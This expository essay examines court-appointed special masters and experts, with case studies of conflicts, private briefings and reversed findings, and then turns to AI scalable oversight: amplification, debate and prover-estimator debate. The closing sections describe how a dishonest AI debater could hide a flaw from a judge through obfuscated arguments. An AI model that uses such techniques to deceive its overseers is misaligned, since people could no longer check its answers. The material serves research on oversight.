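Masters are much more common in MDLs. *Judicial Adjuncts in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2020) examined all 92 product liability MDLs that began between 2004 and 2017 and had closed by April 15, 2019. Together they contained 79,641 lawsuits. Judges appointed a total of 233 helpers in 73 of the 92 MDLs. That count includes magistrate judges, mediators, accountants and people who process settlement claims, as well as special masters.

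Special masters worked in 31 of the proceedings, or about a third. Hanks had earlier reported 20% for MDLs of all kinds that closed in 2011 and 2012. Burch and Williams found no sign that judges were appointing more helpers over time. But *Managing MDLs* (Engstrom, Holland-Stergar and Foulkes, 2025) reports that MDLs have grown from about 1% of federal civil cases in 1991 to at least 65%. A master in one of these proceedings can affect thousands of people, which a count of proceedings does not show.

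Some people serve as masters repeatedly. Cathy Yanni, an arbitrator at a private firm, was a settlement master in litigation over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, a master for pelvic mesh settlements, and one of three masters in the national opioid litigation. As with Judge Albright's technical advisers in Waco, reappointment rewards experience but gives masters a reason to please whoever chooses them. Burch and Williams note that the lawyers often share in that choice with the judge. In 22 confidential interviews with people who worked on MDLs, they heard conflicting accounts. One was that judges supervised their helpers closely, and the other was that lawyers and private helpers who met in case after case made arrangements that benefited both.

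### Agreement and accuracy

Courts would usually follow experts and masters if they were almost always right and judges could recognize this. Courts would also follow them if judges deferred to answers they could not check. Outcomes would also match the reports if the parties settled on the recommended terms before anyone had tested them.

The table below gives three invented examples in which every case depends on a yes-or-no question. In all three, the rate of agreement is about 88%, as in the 1993 survey (51 of 58).

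| Assumption | Outcome matches the expert | Outcome is right |
|---|---|---|
| The expert and judge decide independently, and each is right 94% of the time | 89% | 94% |
| The expert is right 60% of the time; the judge follows the expert in 76% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest | 88% | 58% |
| The expert and judge are each right 72% of the time; 70% of cases settle on the expert's terms, and the judge decides the rest independently | 88% | 72% |

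In the second example, the courts do only slightly better than chance, but a survey that asked about agreement would not reveal it.

There is some evidence that judges defer to masters and experts, but they do not always do so. One judge told Cecil and Willging that he had been in "almost total ignorance" of the software industry when he appointed an expert, which left him little basis for checking the answer. In the 2000 study, a judge whose decision was reversed on appeal said that, in hindsight, he or she would have checked each step of the master's reasoning more carefully. In *Hall*, however, Judge Jones rejected testimony that his own epidemiologist had advised him to accept.

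The best evidence of accuracy would come from checking an expert's answer against facts the expert did not have, which is occasionally possible. In one of the 1993 interviews, a judge described a suit to stop the construction of a school for disabled children on what might have been a seismic fault. The two sides' well-qualified experts disagreed bitterly. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the construction. The judge did not have to take the expert's word, because the test results were themselves evidence.

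Researchers could measure deference by asking judges to write down a tentative answer before reading the report, then counting how often the judges changed it. If judges nearly always switched to the expert's view on chemistry but not on contracts, that would suggest they were deferring on questions they could not check. A second expert could also answer the same question without seeing the first expert's work. For settlements, researchers would have to compare the terms with the report, but the terms are often confidential. Even a close match might only show that both sides wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

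None of the three studies collected this kind of data. Farrell noted in 1994 that the courts did not even keep uniform records of appointments. The easiest study would use court files to record which findings the parties disputed, how technical those findings were, and which the judge changed. It would show how closely judges review masters, but not whether the final answers were right.

### The argument for more appointments

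CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* quotes Cecil as saying that when his research began in 1990, he found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments. The article adds that if scientific opinion forms a bell curve and each side hires experts from its own end, the court may never hear from anyone in the middle.

In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) makes a similar argument about lawsuits in which damages depend on rigorous data analysis. He had served as a neutral economist for Judge Richard Posner, so he knew the work but also had an interest in recommending it.

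The argument for using masters is mostly about efficiency. In 2019 the American Bar Association urged judges to consider masters from the start of a case, arguing that masters save money by dealing with issues before they become disputes. Saferight and Dzialo quote former federal judge Shira Scheindlin, who wrote in 2017 that masters reduce cost and delay, which she called "somewhat surprising".

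Burch and Williams found that MDLs with special masters lasted 66% longer than those without. After they accounted for the number of lawsuits, the type of outcome and whether the claims involved personal injury, a proceeding with any kind of helper was still 43% less likely to end at any given time. The helpers may not have caused the delay. Judges may appoint them when they expect a difficult case, and three controls can't capture everything that makes a case difficult. But the finding does weaken the Bar Association's claim that masters reliably speed cases up. The Bar Association had little systematic evidence for it. Only 14% of the lawyers surveyed for the study it commissioned responded, and neither of the study's two case studies involved an MDL.

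About half of the lawyers whom Willging and colleagues interviewed about cases with a pretrial or trial appointment thought the appointment had led to a quicker resolution. Most said it had made the case more expensive, though some considered the cost worthwhile. Almost all thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but the researchers had picked these cases for their interesting features and did not treat them as typical.

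Masters' bills can be large. In the MDL over the diabetes drug Actos, one special master charged more than $4.7 million and his deputy more than $1.3 million. In Burch and Williams's data, plaintiffs alone paid for 54% of the private helpers, and the amount was undisclosed or sealed for 63% of private appointments. Without the amount, people outside the case can't easily judge whether a master saved money.

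Parties also lose some control over their case. One judge told Cecil and Willging, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." In the 2000 study, a lawyer whose client had benefited from a neutral expert's findings still thought both sides were at a disadvantage because such an expert was "essentially going to decide those issues". The opposing lawyer thought the judge should not have appointed the expert.

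Burch and Williams recommend that judges use magistrate judges more, because taxpayers pay their salaries and they do not depend on the parties for future work. That would answer many of the objections to hiring private lawyers to manage discovery, but it would help less with difficult science. In the 2000 study, half of the masters appointed for pretrial or trial work said a magistrate judge could have done all of it, and most of those masters were magistrate judges themselves. The other half said their work required technical knowledge that most magistrate judges do not have.

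## When were delegated findings wrong or set aside?

Courts adopt most masters' reports, so the cases that went wrong are exceptions. Some involve mistakes, such as the claim constructions that the Federal Circuit reversed. A court can also set aside work without finding a mistake in it, because the person who did it was partial, briefed the judge in private or had no clear role. Lessig's appointment in the *Microsoft* case ended before he had made any findings.

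In three of the five cases below, the appeals court objected to the process and did not decide whether the advice was right. In the other two, both about rivers, the Supreme Court disagreed with a master on a point of law.

### Advisers with a duty to one side

In December 2001, Judge Alfred Wolin of the federal court in New Jersey took over the bankruptcies of five companies facing asbestos claims. He called himself an asbestos "neophyte" and appointed five advisers who knew the field well. According to the Third Circuit's *In re Kensington International* (2004), they could advise him, mediate disputes and hold conferences, and he could make any of them a special master without further notice. One adviser, retired state judge Judson Hamlin, also drafted opinions for him in all five cases.

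Wolin told the parties that he would need to meet lawyers without their opponents present, would do so "sparingly", and would treat any objection as waived. The advisers' bills later recorded more than 325 hours of private meetings with lawyers. Wolin also met the advisers as a group four times in early 2002, for 18 hours in total, to learn about the main issues. A lawyer for asbestos victims attended one of these meetings. One adviser recalled the lawyer calling an expert who had worked for USG, one of the bankrupt companies, "a charlatan".

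Two months before Wolin appointed Hamlin, a different court had made Hamlin the representative of future claimants in the bankruptcy of G-I Holdings, another asbestos company. Future claimants are people who have been exposed to asbestos but are not yet ill. A bankruptcy plan must set money aside for them, so somebody has to bargain on their behalf. Hamlin then hired David Gross, another of Wolin's advisers, as his lawyer. Both men therefore had a duty to get as much as they could for future claimants in one bankruptcy while giving neutral advice in five others. The cases raised many of the same questions, such as the deadline for filing claims.

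Wolin knew about this almost from the start but did not tell the parties. USG found out in January 2002 and warned him by letter that an unhappy party might later use it to attack a settlement plan. USG then did nothing more for over a year and a half. Lawyers for two creditors' committees also knew.

The challenge came from outside this group. Mark Brodsky was a portfolio manager at an investment firm that worked for the owners of Kensington, one of Owens Corning's creditors. In September 2003, another creditor pointed him to a court opinion in the G-I case, and he noticed that it listed Gross as a lawyer for the future claimants' representative. About two weeks later, Kensington asked for Wolin's removal.

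Wolin halted discovery on the request. In December 2003 the Third Circuit declined to rule because the record was too thin, and told him to let the parties investigate. Hamlin then testified that he would not have addressed the filing deadline for injury claims, because he was dealing with that issue in the G-I case. He also said the advisers had not discussed a deadline with Wolin, but three of the other advisers testified that they had. Hamlin had relied on his own judgment to avoid certain topics, and nobody else could check.

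In a 102-page ruling, *In re Owens Corning*, Wolin refused to step down. Two of the bankrupt companies and the representatives of asbestos victims supported him. He argued that the private meetings were safe because each side could come in after the other and rebut it. The Third Circuit answered that the lawyers could not rebut statements they had not heard. Wolin also thought that only someone experienced in this kind of bankruptcy could fairly judge how the arrangement looked. The appeals court preferred the view of an ordinary person, because insiders get used to conflicts of interest.

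In May 2004 the court disqualified Wolin from three of the bankruptcies by two votes to one. It found no sign that he was actually biased, but disqualification requires only that a reasonable person who knew the facts might doubt the judge's impartiality. Judge Fuentes, dissenting, argued that every expert has opinions and may have clients who would gain from a ruling, and pointed out that Gross and Hamlin represented nobody in Wolin's cases. He was right that a court could find few specialists without opinions, but Gross and Hamlin had taken on a legal duty to argue one side of the questions on which they were advising Wolin, which is a much stronger reason to doubt their advice.

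The court left Wolin's earlier rulings in place because nobody had asked to overturn them. The main harm was delay, which the appeals court had estimated in December at a year or more for the Owens Corning case. Wolin had heard evidence on whether to merge the debts of Owens Corning and its subsidiaries, which would have eliminated more than $1 billion in guarantees held by banks, but he had not yet ruled. Fuentes expected that another judge would have to retry the issue.

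Fuentes also suspected that Kensington wanted a new judge because it expected to lose. That may be true, but perhaps nobody would have paid for the challenge if less money had been at stake. Wolin announced his retirement after the decision, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *District Court Judge Disqualified from Asbestos-related Bankruptcy Cases*. His replacement in the Owens Corning case approved the merger of debts in October 2004, and the Third Circuit reversed that ruling the next year.

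An ordinary appeal would probably not have exposed the conflict. The advisers filed no reports that a party could object to, and Wolin's rulings did not show who had influenced them. The clue was in a public opinion from another court. If Wolin had disclosed his advisers' other work, as Rule 53 now requires of special masters, the parties could have objected before he relied on them. In the breast implant litigation, the complaint about Tugwell's payments did much less damage, partly because the lawyers could question him under oath.

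### A private preview of the findings

Patients sued Illinois over the state's mental health system, and the trial judge appointed three experts to investigate it, with both sides' consent. The Seventh Circuit's *In the Matter of James R. Edgar* (1996), usually called *Edgar v. K.L.*, explains that the experts could interview patients and staff without lawyers in the room so that people would speak freely. The experts then began to meet the judge in private. Illinois knew about the meetings, but the judge had described them as administrative and "social".

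One meeting on September 7, 1994, lasted three and a half hours. Illinois later obtained a detailed agenda for it, written by a panel member. Under the heading "General Findings", the agenda listed shortcomings in the state's hospitals, and the panel used it as the outline for its final report. Two weeks after learning of the agenda, the state asked the judge to withdraw.

The judge refused, and he blocked the state's attempts to question the people who had been there, citing a "judicial privilege". The Seventh Circuit reasoned that no privilege covers travel plans or computer time, so by claiming one he had in effect admitted that the meeting dealt with the substance of the case. The plaintiffs argued that the parties had agreed to private meetings when they agreed to the panel. But the final appointing order left out a sentence from early drafts that would have allowed the panel to talk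 to the judge without lawyers.

The meeting mattered because the panel had used an unorthodox method, which Illinois might have challenged under *Daubert*. The judge said the private meetings helped him make sure the panel's report would be admissible. Illinois would then have had to persuade him to reject a method he had already discussed and apparently approved. He had also begun to treat the panel's opinions as facts, such as its claim that the hospitals lacked "sophisticated clinical leadership". The appeals court thought the state was entitled to dispute that claim.

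The experts had become partisan as well. In December 1995 one of them, Robert Okin, wrote to the judge that he wanted time to brief newspaper editorial boards before the report's release. "This fight needs to be won on the street, not just in court," he wrote. He did not send the lawyers a copy of the letter.

The appeals court removed the judge in July 1996, a month before the trial was due to start. It also ruled that the panel could no longer present itself as court-appointed, and left the next judge to decide whether the plaintiffs could call its members as their own witnesses. The court did not decide whether the panel was right about the hospitals, and conditions may have been as bad as the panel reported.

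At trial, Illinois could have cross-examined the experts and perhaps exposed errors in their findings, but this would not have revealed what they had told the judge in private. An appeals court would have found no mention of the September meeting in the trial record. The agenda was the only evidence of the meeting, and the state got it just in time. The Seventh Circuit had held in earlier cases that a party who knows of such a problem and lets the trial go ahead cannot complain afterwards.

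Similar complaints arose over two special masters in a long-running suit about money the federal government holds in trust for individual Native Americans. The D.C. Circuit (2004) recounts that people under investigation for contempt in that case alleged private communications between the masters and others. By then that court had ordered one master removed, and the other had resigned. The people under investigation also wanted to suppress reports the masters had already written.

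### An expert whose job nobody defined

Enforma sold diet supplements such as Fat Trapper Plus and Exercise in a Bottle. In 2000 it paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $10 million to settle charges of false advertising, and promised to make certain weight-loss claims only if it had reliable scientific evidence for them. In 2002 the FTC accused it of breaking that promise and asked the court to hold it in contempt.

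In *Federal Trade Commission v. Enforma Natural Products, Inc* (Beezer, 2004), the trial judge, Spencer Letts, wanted an expert to review the evidence and help narrow the dispute. Both sides proposed David Heber, who ran a center for research on plant-based supplements at UCLA, according to The Tan Sheet's *FTC v. Enforma*. The FTC and Enforma then sent Letts very different lists of questions for Heber. Letts adopted neither, so Heber's only written instructions were to evaluate "matters related to the science at issue" and advise the court.

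Letts also told the parties that Heber would "tell [the court] who's right", and that he would probably agree with Heber whichever side Heber took. On October 30, 2002, Letts met the lawyers, their experts and Heber. Nobody took an oath or made a record, and Letts was out of the room for part of the meeting. Later that day he signed the FTC's proposed order restricting sales of two of Enforma's products and copied the FTC's findings word for word.

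The two sides disagreed about what Heber had said, a dispute that a transcript would have settled. Letts recalled him saying that Enforma's evidence was inadequate. Enforma claimed that, while Letts was out of the room, Heber confirmed that Fat Trapper Plus does trap fat. Both accounts may be true, because a substance might bind fat in the gut without causing anyone to lose weight.

On appeal, Enforma argued that Heber was a court-appointed expert, so it should have been able to see a report and cross-examine him. The FTC called him a technical adviser, to whom those rights did not apply. Enforma also said Heber had arrived with a stack of papers it never saw. The Ninth Circuit could not tell which role he had, and noted that either could be a problem, because a technical adviser should not have relied on studies from outside the record and an expert witness should have faced questions about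 them.

The court threw out that order and a second one. The second order was based on an agreement between the parties, but Letts had changed its terms and added a statement that he had found Enforma in contempt at the October meeting. He could not have done so, because he had set the contempt hearing for November. The Ninth Circuit also endorsed, but did not require, the safeguards from Judge Tashima's dissent in the California teachers' case. The Federal Circuit had predicted that endorsement in *TechSearch*.

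The decision did not establish that the supplements worked. Beezer thought there was a strong possibility that any of Letts's likely reasons for rejecting Enforma's studies would have survived an appeal, but nobody could tell which reason he had used. Here ordinary review caught the failure, since Enforma appealed the next day and the missing record was obvious, but could not repair it. Letts wanted to reconstruct the October meeting some five months later, but Enforma had him disqualified, and the case went to another judge.

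### The right answer under the wrong standard

Suits between states can begin in the Supreme Court. The justices do not hear witnesses themselves, so they usually send the whole case, including the question of who should win, to a special master. Under *La Buy*, a trial judge could not do this over a party's objection. The parties can object to the master's report by filing "exceptions", and the justices then review the record independently.

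Florida sued Georgia in 2013 over a shared river system. Georgia uses two of the rivers to supply Atlanta and irrigate farms. They join to form the Apalachicola River, which flows through Florida into a bay known for its oysters. The oyster population collapsed in 2012, and Florida blamed Georgia for taking too much water.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Georgia* (2021), the first master, Ralph Lancaster, held a five-week trial after 18 months of discovery. He required Florida to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that limiting Georgia's water use would help. He assumed that Georgia had harmed Florida, but still recommended against Florida because the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which operates dams on the rivers, was not a party and could hold back any water that Georgia saved.

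In June 2018 the Court ruled five to four that this was too strict. Fowler explains on SCOTUSblog that a state must meet the demanding standard to prove that it has suffered a serious injury, but not to show that a court order could help. Justice Thomas was among the dissenters. The majority sent the case back for findings on the questions Lancaster had skipped, including whether Georgia had caused any serious harm.

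Lancaster retired, and the Court appointed Paul Kelly, a federal appeals judge, in his place that August (U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Georgia* (2018)). Kelly received further briefs and heard argument but did not hold a new trial. His report recommended against Florida for several independent reasons. In 2021 the justices unanimously agreed with him that Florida had not proved its case on injury and causation.

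Florida's case on the oysters was a chain of causes, and the Court looked at the evidence for each link:

| Florida's claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Georgia's farms used too much water, which lowered the river | A federal agency mainly blamed drought and the Corps' operation of its reservoirs |
| Low flow made the bay much saltier | In 2012 the bay would have been less salty by well under 10 parts per thousand even if Georgia had used no water at all |
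| Saltier water brought in predators | One of Florida's experts said salinity had to fall by more than 10 parts per thousand to reduce attacks by rock snails, a major predator |
| The predators wiped out the oysters | Oyster density fell 78% on average where harvesting was heaviest, but rose 3% to 13% where it was lighter or Florida had put back shells for young oysters to grow on; salinity was about the same |

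Another of Florida's experts estimated that a limit like the one Florida wanted would have raised the mass of oysters at two major oyster beds by less than 1.5%. The justices said they lacked the expertise to settle the scientific debate about the collapse, but they did not need to settle it, because Florida had the burden of proof and its own experts had undermined its case.

Lancaster's legal reasoning was therefore wrong, but the case ended as he had recommended. Florida noticed the error because Lancaster's written report stated the standard he was using, and the ordinary process of filing exceptions was enough to correct it. But almost three years passed between the two Supreme Court decisions, and much of that delay might have been avoidable. Lancaster had just heard five weeks of evidence, and if he had also made findings on harm and causation, the Court could have decided those questions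 in 2018. Kelly gave several grounds for his recommendation, so it could have stood even if the Court had rejected one of them.

### A settlement one party had not joined

E&E News' *Justices give Fla. another chance to prevail in water war* notes that the justices heard the Florida case on the same day in January 2018 as a dispute between Texas, New Mexico and Colorado over the Rio Grande. Both cases raised the question of how far the federal government should be involved in such suits.

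The three states share the Rio Grande under a 1938 agreement. New Mexico delivers water to a reservoir well north of the Texas border, and a federal agency releases it to farmers in southern New Mexico and Texas. Texas complained that New Mexico was letting people pump groundwater downstream of the reservoir, which drew off water meant for Texas. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to join the case and make similar claims.

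After the first part of a trial, the states reached a settlement that would have measured Texas's share near El Paso and allowed pumping at the levels of 1951 to 1978, which were much higher than in 1938. The federal government objected, but the special master, Judge Michael Melloy, recommended in 2023 that the Court approve the deal. He considered it fair and consistent with the 1938 agreement, and thought the federal government could take its remaining complaints to other courts.

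The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in *Texas v. New Mexico* (2024), again by five votes to four. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, held that the states could not settle the federal government's claims without its consent. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that the Court should have followed Melloy's recommendation. In August 2025 the states and the federal government announced a new settlement.

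The majority disagreed with the master about who had the power to stop a settlement. It did not reject his account of the river or the pumping, so it would be misleading to count this as an error in the same sense as a wrong calculation. If one more justice had shared his view, his recommendation would have prevailed. Ordinary review worked well here because the federal government had opposed the deal from the start, the terms were in writing, and judges are qualified to answer the disputed question.

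### What the published cases leave out

If nobody detects an error, no court writes an opinion about it. The challengers in these cases also had unusual resources. They were investors, a company that could afford to pay the FTC $10 million, two states and the federal government. An injured worker with a small claim would be much less likely to read opinions in somebody else's bankruptcy or pay for an emergency petition to an appeals court.

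The problems with private communication were discovered partly by luck. Brodsky happened to see a familiar name, and Illinois happened to get the agenda. In both cases, the judge initially blocked attempts to find out more. Similar meetings may have taken place in other cases without a written agenda, or a party may have learned of a conflict and kept quiet, as USG did for more than a year and a half.

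Published opinions probably also overrepresent faults that judges can easily recognize, such as a conflict of interest or a wrong standard of proof. Appeals judges are much less likely to spot an error in an adviser's chemistry, and they can often decide a case on procedural grounds without examining the chemistry. Some of the work they set aside may also have been accurate, so a count of these decisions could miss many wrong findings and include some right ones.

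Researchers could estimate the number of undetected errors by having two people check the same findings separately. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second checker has found 6 of the first checker's 20 errors, or 30%. If the second checker finds 30% of all errors, then the total is 50, because 15 is 30% of 50. Together the two have found 29 different errors, so about 21 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both checkers will tend to miss errors that are hard for anyone to see.

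## How does recursive task decomposition work in AI oversight?

Undetected errors are also a central worry in scalable oversight. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate the models' answers, and a model learns to produce answers that earn high ratings. If a question is too hard for the raters, they may give a high rating to an answer that is convincing but wrong. Researchers hope to prevent this with recursive task decomposition, which splits a task into pieces small enough for people to check.

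Most of this work began with two designs from 2018: iterated amplification, in which a person coordinates many copies of a model, and debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. Researchers later found a serious weakness in both designs, and the newest theoretical work is an attempt to repair it.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions that no person could answer or grade alone. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The developers could train a model on how such systems turned out in the long run, but each new result would take ten years to arrive. Instead, they would train it like this:

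1. A person reads the question and thinks of a subquestion that would help, such as which design costs less.
2. A copy of the model answers. The person then asks further subquestions, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

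At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. At each stage, the model learns from the answers that it and the person produce together, which are a little better than those it would give alone. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person time.

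After training, the model answers in one go and may reach its answer in a completely different way. It no longer produces a tree of subquestions, so a user cannot check the answer by reading through one.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known answers, using a computer program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model had to work out where an item would end up after dozens of repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the program asked where it would be after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after 16 more.

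The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Its training used the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

These puzzles come with a known way to split them, so the results do not show that people can split real questions well. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic because organizations often outperform individuals, and they expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees. The team needs to be only slightly better than one copy, and the copies have no office politics or conflicting interests. The last point assumes that training has given the copies the intended goal, which is one of the things oversight is supposed to check.

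### Debate

In amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having an opposing model look for weak points instead. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins and the other loses. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, training should push both models toward honesty.

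The judge does not need to see every argument, because the models follow a single disputed branch. Suppose one model, Alice, says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are actually 25. Alice must split the range in two and give a count for each half, and her counts must add up to 26. At least one count is false, so the other model, Bob, picks a false one. They repeat this on the half he picks until one number is left.

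| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks a few additions and sees that 99 is 9 × 11, so Alice loses. A debate over a range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits.

Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show how much a limited judge could learn in theory. A judge who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, including some that need little memory but might take an extremely long time to solve. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

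"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 74.4%. It reached 88.9% if the dishonest player had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. That rule left the judge only two digits to choose between instead of ten, so 74.4% is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%. Unlike debaters using words, who can lie about almost anything, the players could not lie about the pixels themselves.

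Irving and colleagues expected human judges to cause other problems. If one debater starts with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. It may also be hard to combine several kinds of weak evidence when the debate examines only one of them.

### The arithmetic of recombination

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, all of them necessary, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Longer arguments need much more reliable steps:

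| Number of necessary steps | Each 95% reliable | Each 99% reliable | Each 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Correlation between errors can make the whole argument more or less reliable. If one misunderstanding causes every error, the ten steps are either all right or all wrong, and the argument is right 95% of the time. If the errors never coincide, it is right only 50% of the time. In an intermediate case, where a shared misunderstanding makes all ten steps wrong 3% of the time and independent errors lower each step's overall reliability to 95%, the argument is right about 79% of the time.

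Correlated errors do more harm when the overseer relies on repeated checks. If three independent checkers vote on each step and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the chance of judging all ten steps of the argument correctly rises from 60% to 93%. That chance stays at 60% if the three always make the same mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, so adding more copies may help much less than adding independent checkers.

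The person or model that combines the subanswers can also make a mistake, such as drawing a conclusion that the subanswers do not support, even if each one is correct.

### Experiments on splitting arguments and books

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

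Some participants then saw the quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought told others to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was. It accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. At one passing mark, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it kept out nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Requiring every step to pass probably contributed to the rejection of true claims, because each additional step is another chance to reject a good argument by mistake.

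Ought chose that passing mark after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on it. With another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims in the experiment. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps. The experiment also did not show that arguments with subclaims worked better than those with quotations alone.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that the subclaims failed to support the claim, and the second expert could not point this out because the rules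 allowed only quotations.

In another case, the quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for some activists, which made it plausible that they were in high school. The rest of the review suggested they were adults, but no short passage made this clear. Ought thought larger arguments and written rebuttals would help with such cases, but had not yet tested this.

OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied decomposition to a much larger task. A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. The paper describes this as a form of iterated amplification with two changes. The researchers decided in advance how to split the task, and they began training with the smallest pieces.

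A person can judge the summary of a short section without reading the whole book, which makes this method practical. But a detail that looks minor in chapter 2 may matter in chapter 30. If the chapter 2 summary leaves it out, no later step can recover it from the summaries alone. A person who checks each step separately might approve all of them even though the final summary misses the point of the book.

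Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges check other models' answers more accurately. It also cites the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025, in which one model criticized a mathematical proof and another criticized the criticism. This is close to debate, although mathematics has unusually clear standards for what counts as an error.

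*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) returns to the concern about judges. Its instructions to the debating models fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn and vary only how the debater connects them. This allows a comparison of how a judge reacts to the same facts presented in different ways.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range contains the lie. But in *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

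For example, a computer can quickly prove that a huge number is not prime, even when its factors are practically impossible to find. Suppose Alice falsely says that such a number is prime. She divides the candidates for its smallest prime factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten again, and after six rounds his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in a million.

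Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find. But they also described a general method that looks less suspicious. To defend a false conclusion, the debater picks a related statement that nobody in the debate can settle, then claims both that the statement is true and that if it is true, the conclusion follows. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, then eight. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

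An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then say that the argument probably contains a mistake that nobody can find. The judge sees almost the same thing whether or not there is a mistake. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to decide correctly between the two sides on it.

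The difficulty also affects amplification. The person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer reliably, and may be unable to tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws.

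One response was to stop splitting tasks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

### Prover-estimator debate

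*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different response, which keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover model, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator model, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

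Alice earns most of her reward by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Before each new split, she says whether his probability for the current claim is too high or too low. His probabilities for the claim's parts then imply a new probability for the claim. If the new probability differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, she gains the difference; otherwise she loses it. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new probability. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.

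In the example with ten ranges, Bob knows that one claim is false, so he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge can check a range directly, and that Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so her average gain is zero. She could gain on average only if she knew something about where the factor was, and in the proof, Bob has enough computing power to use whatever Alice can work out.

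However, Bob can also use low probabilities of error against a good argument. Suppose Alice's argument has ten necessary steps, all of them true. Bob gives each step a 95% chance of being true and says that no two steps would be wrong at once, so the whole argument has a 50% chance of being right. He is badly wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can expose an error of only five percentage points on any single step.

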